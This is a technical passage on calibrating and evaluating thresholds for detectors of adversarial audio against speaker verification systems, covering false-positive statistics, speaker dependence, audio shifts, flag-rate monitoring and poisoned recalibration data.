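Recomputing $\tau$ for a new verifier or transform requires a set of genuine samples, and the size of that set determines how far the realised false positive rate may be from $\alpha$. If $\tau$ is the $k$-th largest of $n$ calibration scores, the expected rate is $k/(n+1)$, but this is an average over calibration sets, and the designer has only one. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that the rate differs between calibration sets but stays fixed once calibration is complete. A designer who gets a rate of 1.5% instead of 1% will therefore have that rate until the next recalibration.

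### How much the rate varies

Let $R$ be the realised rate, meaning the share of all genuine samples from the same source that score above $\tau$. If the calibration scores are independent and never tie, then

$$R \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves an equivalent result for the share of samples below the threshold. Replacing each score with the share of genuine samples that score above it gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. $R$ is the share for $\tau$, so it is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such independent random values, which has the Beta distribution above. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to Vovk's 2012 paper.

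With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the conformal rule gives $k = 10$. The mean of $R$ is 1.00% and its standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points. The middle 90% of calibration sets give rates between about 0.54% and 1.57%. For a bank with 100,000 genuine calls a day, that range is about 540 to 1,570 wrongly flagged calls a day. In the earlier example with 20 scores, the conformal threshold of 0.068 has an expected rate of 9.5%, but the middle 90% runs from 1.8% to 21.6%.

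*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the tail of this distribution to work out how often a bad calibration set occurs. The chance that $R$ exceeds $\alpha$ has a simple form. Let $q$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of genuine samples exceed. The realised rate is above $\alpha$ when $\tau$ is below $q$, which happens when fewer than $k$ calibration scores exceed $q$. Each score does so with probability $\alpha$, so

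$$P(R > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) uses the same sum, counted from the other end, to choose thresholds for classifiers. With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 1\%$, the sum is 46% for the conformal rule and 58% for the *MDD* rule, which uses the 11th largest score as the threshold. Similarly, in a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), only about half of the classifiers had a true error rate below $\alpha$ when the threshold merely kept the error rate on the available data at or below $\alpha$.

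If a designer promises customers a false positive rate of at most 1% and sets the threshold in the usual way, the detector has a roughly even chance of exceeding that rate.

### Minimum sizes

The strictest threshold that the conformal rule can choose is the largest calibration score, with an expected rate of $1/(n+1)$. To bring this down to $\alpha$, the designer needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1,$$

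which is 99 samples for 1%, 999 for 0.1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. These sizes give very rough control. In about 37% of such calibration sets the realised rate is above $\alpha$, and it can easily be two or three times as high.

A designer who wants to be confident about the rate in service needs about three times as many. With $\tau$ at the largest score, the sum above has a single term, $(1-\alpha)^n$, which is the chance that no calibration sample falls in the top share $\alpha$ of scores. Keeping this at or below a chosen risk $\delta$ requires

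$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the minimum is 299 samples for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

Even then, the designer knows only that the rate is probably below $\alpha$. If it is far below, the detector misses attacks that a lower threshold would have caught. How precisely the designer controls the rate depends mainly on $k$, the position of $\tau$ in the ranking, because for small $\alpha$ the standard deviation of $R$ is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times its mean. The table gives the sample sizes at which the expected rate is exactly $\alpha$.

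| Position of $\tau$ | Samples for 1% | Samples for 0.1% | Samples for 0.01% | Middle 90% of realised rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 99 | 999 | 9,999 | 0.05$\alpha$ to 3.0$\alpha$ |
| 10th largest | 999 | 9,999 | 99,999 | 0.54$\alpha$ to 1.57$\alpha$ |
| 100th largest | 9,999 | 99,999 | 999,999 | 0.84$\alpha$ to 1.17$\alpha$ |

Estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within about a sixth of its value takes 10,000 independent genuine samples, which a bank could collect. Estimating a rate of 0.01% with the same relative precision takes a million.

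### Raising the threshold instead

If more samples aren't available, the designer can get the same confidence by raising $\tau$ to a higher-ranked score. With 1,000 samples, setting $\tau$ at the fifth largest score keeps the chance that the rate exceeds 1% to about 3%, while the sixth largest would make it 6.6%. The expected rate at the fifth largest is 0.50%, so the designer aims for half the permitted rate to be fairly sure of staying within it. With 10,000 samples, $\tau$ can be the 84th largest score, and the expected rate is 0.84%.

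In published results, halving the target false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% lowered the detection rate of Wu and colleagues' vocoder detector by 1.5 percentage points at an attack budget of $\epsilon = 10$ and by 3.4 points at $\epsilon = 5$. Chen and colleagues' detector, with the DAC codec, lost only 0.5 and 2.0 points. A good detector therefore loses little from a lower target, and anyone who has to guarantee a false positive rate should probably accept that loss as a safety margin.

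The designer should compute the margin from the Beta distribution, which spreadsheets and statistics packages include. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also gives a simpler upper bound of $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$ on the chance that the realised rate exceeds its target by $\Delta$ or more, but this bound is too loose to be much use for small rates. With 999 samples and a target of 1%, the bound on the chance of a realised rate of 2% or more is 82%, while the actual chance is about 0.5%.

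### Checking the rate on held-out samples

Suppose the designer now runs the frozen detector on 1,000 held-out genuine samples and it flags ten. The estimated false-alarm rate is 1%, but this count is also subject to chance. An exact 95% binomial interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, here roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The chance of ten or fewer false alarms would be 2.5% if the true rate were 1.83%, and the chance of ten or more would be 2.5% if it were 0.48%. The interval applies to the specific threshold in use, however the designer chose it, as long as the held-out samples are independent and were not used to set it.

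Flagging no genuine samples in a small set is weak evidence that a detector's false positive rate is near zero. Chen's test for energy in the pauses flagged none of 120 held-out genuine samples, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 2.5% would also flag none about one time in 20.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the designer needs at least 299 held-out samples with no false alarms, the same number as for calibration because the formula is the same. This test is harsh, since a detector with a true rate of 0.5% would pass it only 22% of the time. With 2,000 samples, the designer can allow up to 12 false alarms and still reach the same conclusion, and that detector would pass 79% of the time.

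The held-out check can also reveal mistakes in the calibration, but the binomial interval is too narrow for this purpose because the held-out count varies with both the calibration set and the held-out set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that this count follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose rate is drawn from the Beta distribution. With 1,000 samples in each set and $k = 10$, a correct procedure produces between 3 and 20 false alarms about 95% of the time. A held-out rate of 1.8%, or 18 false alarms, is therefore no reason to suspect a mistake, although it suggests that the rate in service will exceed 1%. Thirty false alarms would be a reason to look for a mistake.

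### A thousand recordings of 40 people

All of these figures assume independent samples, but samples in speech collections are rarely independent because there are usually many recordings of each speaker. In speaker verification, one recording may also appear in several trials, each with a different enrolment recording. If a transform garbles the shared recording, the score difference will probably be large in most of those trials.

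*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* stresses that the expected rate of $k/(n+1)$ requires only exchangeable scores, while the Beta result requires independent ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one person in a hundred has a voice that the transform always distorts badly, and that everyone else's recordings score low. A calibration set with 40 speakers has a 67% chance of including no such person. The designer would then set $\tau$ too low to pass any of those voices, even with a thousand recordings of each speaker, because recordings of the same person are not independent samples of the population.

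Survey statisticians have a standard correction for milder cases. If there are $m$ samples per speaker, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two samples from one speaker, then $n$ samples are worth about

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For a false positive rate, $\rho$ describes how strongly one false alarm for a speaker predicts another. With 1,000 utterances from 40 speakers, $m$ is 25. If $\rho$ is 0.1, which is an assumption for this example, the denominator is 3.4 and the effective size is about 294. Ten false alarms in the 1,000 utterances are then worth about three in 294, and the 95% interval widens from between 0.5% and 1.8% to between roughly 0.2% and 3%.

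More recordings of the same people soon stop helping. With 40 speakers and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective size cannot exceed 40/0.1, or 400. Spreading the 1,000 utterances over 200 speakers would raise the effective size from 294 to 714. The safest choice is one recording from each speaker, because the samples are then independent if the speakers are. The minimum of 299 samples then requires 299 people.

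Speech researchers have known about this problem for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly runs public evaluations of speaker recognition. In *Data dependency on measurement uncertainties in speaker recognition evaluation*, Wu, Martin and colleagues (2012) say that their earlier study of measurement error assumed independent data. A companion paper, *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, reports that using the same people repeatedly affects the standard error of the evaluation's main cost measure.

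*Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets* (2022) measured how much results depend on the choice of trials by building five versions of a test set, each with different random pairings of the same speakers' recordings. For Canadian speakers, with 50 different-speaker pairs per speaker, a measure that combines the verifier's two error rates was 30% higher in the worst version than in the best. Results varied more for groups with fewer speakers, and most at the ends of the error curve, where one of the error rates is very small. The study tested speaker verification, but a detector with a target rate of 0.1% also works at the end of its error curve.

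### Resampling whole speakers

The designer rarely knows $\rho$, and a handful of false alarms isn't enough to estimate it well. A bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of $\rho$. It repeatedly resamples the data at random, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time to see how much it varies. It needs to draw whole blocks of related recordings, because drawing recordings individually would break the links between recordings of one person. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) explains that breaking these links gives wrong variance estimates for speech recognition errors.

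The simplest block is a speaker. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) compares this method with others on LibriSpeech, where one standard test set has only 40 speakers. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) resamples whole speakers 1,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

The uncertainty in a detector's false alarm rate depends on how the false alarms are spread across speakers. Suppose a test set has 25 recordings from each of 40 held-out speakers, and the detector raises ten false alarms, a rate of 1%. If the ten come from ten different people, resampling speakers gives an interval of 0.5% to 1.6%, about the same as for independent samples. If all ten come from one person, over a third of the resampled sets leave that person out and contain no false alarms, while others include that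 person three times, so the interval runs from 0% to 3%. In the second case, the detector also locks one customer out 40% of the time, which the average rate doesn't show.

The bootstrap fails if the detector flags none of the recordings, because every resampled set then has a false-alarm rate of zero. The designer can instead use the binomial limit, counting speakers rather than recordings. If none of 40 speakers has a false alarm, the share of people who would have at least one in a similar number of recordings could still be about 7%.

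The same study of prosody uses about half of its data to fit the detector, a quarter to choose settings and a quarter to report results. The designer of an adversarial audio detector could divide the speakers in the same proportions for training, calibration and the held-out check.

### What the published rates rest on

None of the main speaker verification studies that set thresholds from genuine samples describes such a check. The 2021 vocoder study and *LMD* each use one set of genuine trials both to set the threshold and to report results, and Chen and colleagues follow the 2021 definition for their codecs. Wu and colleagues describe no separate calibration set for their 2023 mixture model, and neither do *MDD* and the 2026 comparison of purifiers. The table gives each study's strictest target rate and the number of genuine trials above the threshold at that rate.

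| Detector | Genuine trials | Strictest target rate | Trials above $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder, 2021 | 37,720 | 0.1% | 38 |
| Learned mask (*LMD*), 2022 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Mixture of six transforms, 2023 | 37,720 | 0.01% | 4 |
| Neural codecs, 2024 | 37,720 | 0.1% | 38 |
| Masked diffusion (*MDD*), 2025 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Learned noise, 2026 | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |

For *LMD*, Chen and colleagues made six noisy copies of each genuine trial, one to match each of six attack strengths. If they set the threshold on all 6,000 copies together, six copies lie above $\tau$, but all six may come from a single recording.

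None of these studies measured the realised false positive rate on new speakers, so each detection rate corresponds to a false positive rate that only approximates the one in the column heading. The approximation is good for Bai et al. (2025), with 50 trials above the threshold, and reasonable for Bai et al. (2026). With 40 of 4,000 trials above $\tau$, the middle 90% of realised rates would run from 0.8% to 1.3% if the trials were independent.

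The false positive rate is imprecise for the 0.01% results of 2023. Four independent trials above the threshold would be compatible with actual rates from about 0.005% to 0.024%. This matters more for detectors whose performance falls quickly as the threshold rises. Detection with the HiFi-GAN vocoder fell by 25 percentage points, to 54.13%, when the target false positive rate went from 0.1% to 0.01%. At that slope, doubling the rate would add about eight points, so the 54.13% is very imprecise. The combination of six transforms lost only two points, and doubling the rate would add less than one. Its lead of more than eight points over the best single transform is therefore probably real. But the 0.3-point gap between light added noise and the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder could easily be due to having so few trials above the threshold.

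Dependence between trials weakens these figures further. The VoxCeleb1 test set has 40 speakers, with an average of 943 trials each. Treating the trials as 40 separate groups gives a rough estimate of the effect, though it is a simplification because a non-target trial involves two speakers. If $\rho$ were 0.1, all 37,720 trials would be equivalent to about 400 independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.01, they would be equivalent to about 3,600, which couldn't rule out a realised rate of 0.08% even if the detector flagged nothing. The 0.01% target is best read as a very strict setting for these recordings, without a reliable false positive rate.

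The number of trials can also make comparisons look more certain than they are. Chen and colleagues tested whether DAC detects more than the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder and report a p-value of $4.62 \times 10^{-114}$. A value that small is only possible if the test treats thousands of trials as independent. If DAC had done better for all 40 speakers, a test that counts each speaker once would give a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. That would still be very strong evidence for DAC on this attack, so the conclusion may well stand.

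Researchers could measure the realised false-alarm rate with the data they already have by calibrating on 20 of the test speakers, counting false alarms on the other 20, and then swapping the groups. About half of the non-target trials would drop out because they pair speakers from different groups. A larger check would need new speakers. VoxCeleb has 7,363, according to *LMD*, but researchers use most of them to train verifiers and transforms, and scores on voices used in training may be unusually stable.

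## When genuine audio in use differs from the calibration audio

A larger calibration set makes the threshold more precise, but only for recordings from the same source. The expected rate of $k/(n+1)$ requires exchangeable scores, and a call from a moving train isn't exchangeable with a thousand interviews from YouTube. Its score may come from a different distribution, but $\tau$ doesn't change.

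A small amount of unfamiliar audio can produce most of the false positives. Suppose a share $m$ of genuine recordings comes from a condition that the calibration set lacked, and the detector flags a share $r$ of them. The overall rate is then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = (1-m)\,\alpha + m\,r.$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$, $m = 5\%$ and $r = 80\%$, the false-alarm rate is 4.95%, and about four in five false alarms come from the unfamiliar recordings.

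### What moves the scores

A score difference depends on how well the transform reproduces the recording. Background noise, room echo and a cheap microphone all add sound that a vocoder or codec may reproduce badly, and it may also reproduce speech badly in a language that was rare in its training data. An ordinary telephone line removes the high frequencies, and a vocoder trained on full-range speech may add some back.

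Heavy compression can make detectors of synthetic speech much less accurate. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one detector's error rate on a standard collection was 0.34% on the original audio, 0.38% with MP3, AAC and Opus compression at 96 kilobits per second, and 7.97% with the same codecs at 12 kilobits per second. The paper also found that one kind of codec-based training taught detectors to associate codec artefacts with fake speech, which may make them flag genuine compressed calls.

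A new verifier can change the scale of the scores. If an update doubled every score difference in the earlier 20-sample example and the designer left $\tau$ at 0.068, the detector would flag five of the 20 genuine samples instead of one. Operators sometimes rescale scores deliberately, to turn a similarity into a measure of evidence. Chen and colleagues tested this with their learned mask, and the detector's EER was 0.90% both before and after. Rescaling leaves the order of the score differences unchanged, so the EER can't show that a fixed $\tau$ no longer fits the scores. A fixed $\tau$ has to be multiplied by the same factor as the scores.

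### A watermark detector under 13 alterations

The clearest measurement of a shifted false positive rate comes from watermarking. A watermark is a faint signal that a company adds to synthetic speech so that a detector can recognise it later. In *KeyBound*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set their detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on clean, unmarked speech. With the same threshold, they altered 300 unmarked one-second clips in 13 ways and counted how many the detector flagged.

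| Alteration | Unmarked clips flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Volume halved | 0.0% |
| Smoothing | 0.3% |
| Frequencies above 4 kHz reduced | 0.7% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.7% |
| MP3 at 32 kbps | 0.7% |
| Resampling | 1.3% |
| EnCodec at 6 kbps | 3.0% |
| Noise, signal-to-noise ratio 20 dB | 4.7% |
| Echo | 5.0% |
| Griffin-Lim | 5.3% |
| Frequencies below 500 Hz reduced | 10.3% |
| Denoiser | 12.7% |
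| Noise, signal-to-noise ratio 10 dB | 80.3% |

Across 14 conditions, including unaltered audio, the detector flagged at most 1.3% of genuine clips in seven and between 3% and 12.7% in six. In the remaining condition, the louder noise, it flagged four clips in five.

This order would be hard to guess by listening. MP3 compression at a low bitrate did no harm, while weakening the bass raised the rate to ten times the target. The shift occurred even though Zhu and colleagues had included altered, unmarked clips in training so that the detector wouldn't mistake damage for a watermark. The low rates are uncertain, since 1.3% is only four clips and is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 3.4%.

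A shift like this also inflates the detection rate. AudioSeal, another watermark detector in the study, flagged 85% of watermarked clips after EnCodec compression. At the same threshold, it also flagged 58% of compressed clips that had no watermark, so it was mostly reacting to the codec.

A tester can match the threshold to the condition by putting the unmarked clips through the same alteration, setting a new threshold that flags 1% of them, and applying it to the altered watermarked clips. With this new threshold, AudioSeal's detection rate fell from 85% to 9%. The KeyBound detector still found every watermarked clip in all the conditions, even with the louder noise, because the noise had raised the scores of marked and unmarked clips without making them overlap. Recalibration works only if the two sets of scores remain separate after the alteration.

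Some watermark detectors have an advantage here over adversarial audio detectors. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) describes one that compares the recording with a secret sequence of random signs. Unmarked audio has no connection to that sequence, so any agreement between them is due to chance, whatever the audio sounds like. An adversarial audio detector has no such sequence to compare with, and its scores on genuine samples depend entirely on the audio and the software.

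### The same problem in adversarial audio detectors

The over-the-air study by Wang and colleagues tested detectors on genuine speech from Libri-Light, a collection of audiobooks, and VoxCeleb2, whose YouTube clips are noisier. Their simplest detector turns each recording into vectors with a pretrained speech network and measures the distance from the centre of a sphere fitted around genuine samples. The other detectors in the table are the vocoder's score difference and two improved versions of the sphere.

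| Detector | Genuine Libri-Light flagged | Genuine VoxCeleb2 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vocoder score difference | 5.2% | 17.3% |
| Sphere, trained on Libri-Light | 8.0% | 65.7% |
| Sphere, aligned with VoxCeleb2 | 5.0% | 20.9% |
| Aligned sphere with contrastive training | 2.6% | 19.9% |

These thresholds balance the two kinds of error on a validation set, so the percentages don't correspond to any chosen $\alpha$. But each detector used the same threshold for both collections, with about 62,000 recordings in each, so the gaps are a fair measure of the shift. The vocoder's gap is much smaller than the plain sphere's, probably because the score difference compares a recording with a copy of itself, which cancels some of the channel's effect.

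The evidence on noise is more encouraging but narrow. The vocoder detector of Wu and colleagues kept to its 1% target on recordings with Gaussian noise, but they don't report how loud the noise was. Chen and colleagues matched the noise in their genuine samples to the attack's signal-to-noise ratio. When they replaced white noise with recorded noise, speech and music, the EERs of the vocoder and mask detectors stayed between 1.0% and 2.4%. However, each EER uses its own threshold, and noise matched to a barely audible attack is much quieter than a busy street. Light noise therefore seems fairly harmless, but neither study tested a fixed threshold on a very noisy call.

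Tests with loudspeakers have a different gap, because they replayed adversarial samples but not genuine ones. In the over-the-air dataset, about 93% of the adversarial samples were played through one of three loudspeakers and recorded on one of three phones 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio. The genuine test recordings came straight from the two speech collections. In the *FraudWhistler* tests, Wang and colleagues (a different group) played 3,000 adversarial samples in a single room but no genuine recordings, so a detector could have caught every attack by flagging everything recorded in that room.

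Two controls would fix this. Playing genuine recordings through the same loudspeakers would show whether the detector reacts to the perturbation or just to the playback. Recording people as they speak into the same phones in the same room would give the false positive rate for real users, who don't normally use a loudspeaker.

### How a 1% average can hide 5%

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 genuine calls a week, 9,000 in its main language and 1,000 in a second one. The detector flags 50 of these calls in each language. The overall false alarm rate is 1%, but the rate for the second language is 5%, nine times the 0.56% rate for the main language.

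The overall rate depends on the mix of languages, just as it depends on the mix of target and non-target trials. If the second language grew to 30% of calls, the overall rate would rise to about 1.9%. A held-out check with the original mix of languages would not have shown this increase.

The main speaker verification studies don't report false positive rates by language, so the designer has to measure them. A small sample is enough to find a gap this large. If the true rate were 1%, five or more false alarms in 100 calls from different people would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Accent, age, phone type and background noise are also worth checking, although with many groups a few will look bad by chance.

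### Calibrating for the audio in use

The most direct remedy is to calibrate on audio from the channel where the detector will work. A bank can run the detector for some weeks, storing scores without acting on the flags, and set $\tau$ from calls it has confirmed as genuine. This delays the launch and leaves the bank unprotected in the meantime. The bank also has to do the work of confirming the calls and get permission to keep the recordings, or at least the scores. Putting clean recordings through telephone codecs and simulated rooms is easier, but covers only the conditions that the designer thought of.

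Genuine audio from the new channel can also improve the score itself. Wang and colleagues aligned the sphere with VoxCeleb2 by training on about 120,000 of its genuine recordings and pushing the two collections towards the same region. This cut the share of VoxCeleb2 recordings flagged from 65.7% to 20.9%. Pooling the two collections for training helped much less, giving a detector EER of 30.7%, compared with 13.5% for alignment. Even the aligned detector flagged VoxCeleb2 about four times as often as Libri-Light, so it would still need a separate threshold for each.

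A separate threshold for each condition controls that condition's false positive rate, but each threshold needs its own calibration set. At the earlier minimum of 299 independent samples for 95% confidence in a false positive rate of at most 1%, ten conditions require 2,990 samples. The system must also recognise the condition, and an attacker may be able to choose it. If noisy calls get a higher threshold, adding noise to an attack may help it avoid detection, provided the noise doesn't spoil the perturbation. Thresholds based on the claimed account's record, such as the customer's usual language, are harder to exploit because the attacker can't change that record, though they can still pick a victim with a lenient threshold.

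Sometimes the matched threshold is so high that the detector is nearly useless, as with AudioSeal after EnCodec. Asking the caller for another proof of identity would then be better than relying on the detector.

Weighted conformal methods help when the same conditions occur in different proportions. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, trace them to work by Tibshirani and others. Each calibration sample gets a weight $w_i$, which is how common its kind of audio is in use divided by how common it was in the calibration set. The p-value becomes

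$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,d_i \ge d(x)} w_i}{w(x) + \sum_i w_i},$$

where $w(x)$ is the weight of the new recording. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 recordings from an app and 100 from landlines, but half of the real calls come from landlines. Each app recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each landline recording gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 100 landline recordings then make up half the total weight, so the threshold depends heavily on a few recordings. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is only about 360, compared with 1,000 if all the recordings had equal weight.

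Weighting also can't help with a condition missing from the calibration set, because there are no samples to weight. It works only if landline calls still score as they did before, and it corrects only the overall rate. If the system can recognise landline calls and has enough of them, a separate threshold is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

### Monitoring the flag rate

Once the detector is running, the operator can monitor the share of recordings it flags. With 10,000 genuine calls a day and a false positive rate of 1%, the expected number of flags is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the calls are independent. A day with more than 130 flags therefore deserves attention. The baseline should be the rate in the first weeks of service, because random calibration error may have made the true false positive rate differ somewhat from $\alpha$.

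A rise in flags may come from an attack or from a change in genuine audio, and the operator can't tell which from the count alone. Breaking the flags down by phone network, app version and language can help. If they jump on one network on the day it changes its codec, the codec is the likely cause. The operator can also make inexpensive daily test calls with known genuine speech and, at somewhat greater expense, contact a sample of flagged customers another way.

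A fall in the flag rate may be good for customers, but it may also mean that $\tau$ is now too high for the audio and the detector is missing attacks it used to catch.

A shift in genuine audio can often be detected earlier from the share of scores above the calibration median than from the flag rate. If nothing has changed, about half of new genuine recordings should score above that median. Suppose a shift raises that share from 50% to 56% and the flag rate from 1% to 1.5%. In 1,000 calls, the first increase is nearly four standard deviations, while the second is only about 1.6 and could easily be chance. The operator should still watch both, because a problem that affects only a few callers may not move the median.

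### Attackers in the recalibration data

When the audio has changed permanently, the designer has to recalibrate on recent recordings, some of which may come from attackers. Bashari and colleagues studied calibration sets that contain a few unnoticed outliers. In nine datasets, these outliers had high scores and raised the threshold, so the false positive rate fell below $\alpha$ and the test detected fewer new outliers.

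An attacker who gets adversarial recordings into the calibration set can raise $\tau$, which lets more attacks pass. With 1,000 recordings and $\alpha = 1\%$, $\tau$ is the tenth largest score. If five of the recordings are adversarial and have the five highest scores, $\tau$ becomes the fifth largest genuine score and the expected false positive rate drops to 0.5%. If ten are adversarial and have the ten highest scores, $\tau$ is the lowest of those ten scores, and attacks that score no higher will pass. At a target of 1%, an attacker therefore needs to supply only 1% of the calibration set to make $\tau$ an adversarial score.

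Attackers could instead submit recordings with very low scores to lower $\tau$ and get customers flagged, perhaps hoping that the bank will switch the detector off. This takes much more effort, because they would have to supply about half of the 1,000 recordings to double the false positive rate in the same example.

Deleting the highest scores before recalibrating is not safe. If all 1,000 recordings are genuine and the designer deletes the ten highest scores, the conformal rule sets $\tau$ to the ninth largest of the remaining 990. That is the 19th largest of the original set, so the expected false positive rate is 1.9%.

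Automatically recalibrating on calls that the detector passed lowers the threshold each time. Each round leaves out the top 1% of genuine scores, then sets a new threshold that flags another 1% of the rest. Even with no attackers and no change in the audio, the false positive rate would reach about 10.5% after ten recalibrations.

Bashari and colleagues recommend having a person check the highest-scoring samples, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only the confirmed outliers. Checking is harder for adversarial audio than for most data because listeners can barely hear the perturbation, so the bank would have to ask the customer whether they made the call. The bank can also require a person to approve any large increase in $\tau$, and limit each account to one recording in the calibration set so that a single attacker can't fill the top ranks by calling repeatedly.

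## Measuring the detection rate and the cost of errors

Genuine samples are enough to set the threshold, but they can't show how many attacks will score above it. To measure that, a tester attacks the verifier, runs the frozen detector on the resulting audio and counts how many attacks it flags. The count depends on the attack method, its budget and which attacks the tester includes. How useful the count is in practice also depends on how often attacks occur.

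### What the area under the curve hides

Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible $\tau$ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC), which many papers use to summarise a detector, equals the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates of 1% or less make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector that caught no adversarial audio at those rates and all of it at higher rates would still have an AUC of 99%.

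In 2021, Wu and colleagues reported both measures. The table gives their results at $\epsilon = 10$.

| Transform | Area under the curve | Detection at $\alpha$ = 5% | at $\alpha$ = 1% | at $\alpha$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder | 99.12% | 97.30% | 94.76% | 88.60% |
| Griffin-Lim, full spectrogram | 95.87% | 84.64% | 70.62% | 44.72% |
| Griffin-Lim, mel spectrogram | 95.41% | 85.37% | 75.04% | 59.66% |

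At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, Griffin-Lim on mel spectrograms misses 40% of the attacks and the vocoder misses 11%, yet Griffin-Lim's area under the ROC curve is only slightly smaller. Its area is large because it detects an average of about 96% of attacks at false positive rates between 5% and 100%, which are too high for a bank to use. The area can even rank detectors in the wrong order. Griffin-Lim has a slightly larger area with full spectrograms than with mel spectrograms, but detects 15 percentage points fewer attacks at $\alpha = 0.1\%$.

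The main result should therefore be the detection rate at a threshold fixed in advance. The full curve is a useful supplement for readers who want a different $\alpha$, but an ordinary plot squeezes rates below 1% into a thin strip at the edge. A logarithmic axis spreads them out, as does the detection error tradeoff plot, which Chen and colleagues used for their learned mask.

An evaluation should give a separate detection rate for each attack and budget. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the vocoder's detection rate averages 86.8% over the four budgets but is only 68.58% at $\epsilon = 5$, and attackers can choose that budget. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors for images, reports a detection rate and a false positive rate for each attack.

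### Attacks that failed

The review counts only attacks that fooled the classifier, while most of the speaker verification studies count every sample the attack produced. This difference can change the results a lot.

Chen and colleagues tested their detectors on transferred attacks, which they built on one verifier and used against another. The detectors' EERs were between about 36% and 57%, compared with 50% for random scores. They attribute these high error rates mainly to failed attacks, since at most 23% of the transferred samples fooled the verifier. A failed attack, like a weak one, may leave little for the transform to undo.

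They then removed the failed samples and measured the EERs again, for the basic iterative method against ECAPA-TDNN:

| Attack steps | Vocoder | Mask with keep-or-delete term | Mask without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.33% | 44.44% | 40.74% |
| 10 | 38.71% | 35.48% | 32.26% |
| 20 | 42.00% | 32.00% | 22.00% |
| 50 | 30.84% | 28.97% | 23.36% |
| 100 | 29.25% | 29.25% | 23.13% |
| 200 | 30.00% | 28.33% | 20.00% |

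The EERs improved but were still poor. Against successful white-box attacks, the same detectors had EERs between 0.84% and 5.18%, so failed attacks only partly explain the poor results. Chen and colleagues suggest that successful transferred attacks only just cross the acceptance threshold, while white-box attacks go far beyond it. Many of the successful transfers probably started close to the threshold and needed only a small change in score to cross it.

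An EER of 20% means the detector catches 80% of attacks while flagging 20% of genuine samples. At $\alpha = 1\%$, it catches at most 80% of attacks, and probably far fewer.

The results for the weakest attacks are based on very few samples. All three EERs in the first row are exact multiples of 1/27, which suggests that only 27 samples succeeded at that setting. The difference between 33.33% and 44.44% would then be three samples. The 50-step results are consistent with a total of 107 successful samples.

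The best detector also depends on the kind of attack. At 200 steps, the mask without the keep-or-delete term had the lowest EER of the three on transferred attacks but the highest, 4.32%, on white-box attacks.

Measuring the detection rate only on successful attacks is reasonable, but the paper should also give the attack success rate, because a detection rate based on 27 successes in 1,000 attempts describes a rare event. *STEP* (2026) reports both for audio backdoors, where someone has tampered with a model's training so that a particular sound triggers a wrong answer. The researchers played the triggers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three devices. The detector caught every sample that had fooled the model, and the paper gives the attack success rate for each device.

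### Getting past both the detector and the verifier

An impostor does harm only if the detector misses the attack and the verifier accepts the speaker. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) defines a successful attack in this way, as one that changes the prediction and also evades detection. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) turns this into a measure called the undetected rate. For a verifier it is

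$$U(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in T_{adv} : x \text{ fools the verifier and } d(x) \le \tau\}|}{|T_{adv}|}.$$

The denominator includes every attempt, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether to drop failed ones. Plotting $U$ against the false positive rate shows the security of the whole system at each threshold.

Wu and colleagues (2023) tested attacked impostor recordings. Without a detector, the verifier accepted about 95% of them. The table shows the share that got past both the detector and the verifier.

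| Transform | $\alpha$ = 1% | $\alpha$ = 0.1% | $\alpha$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six transforms combined | 0.17% | 0.78% | 2.15% |
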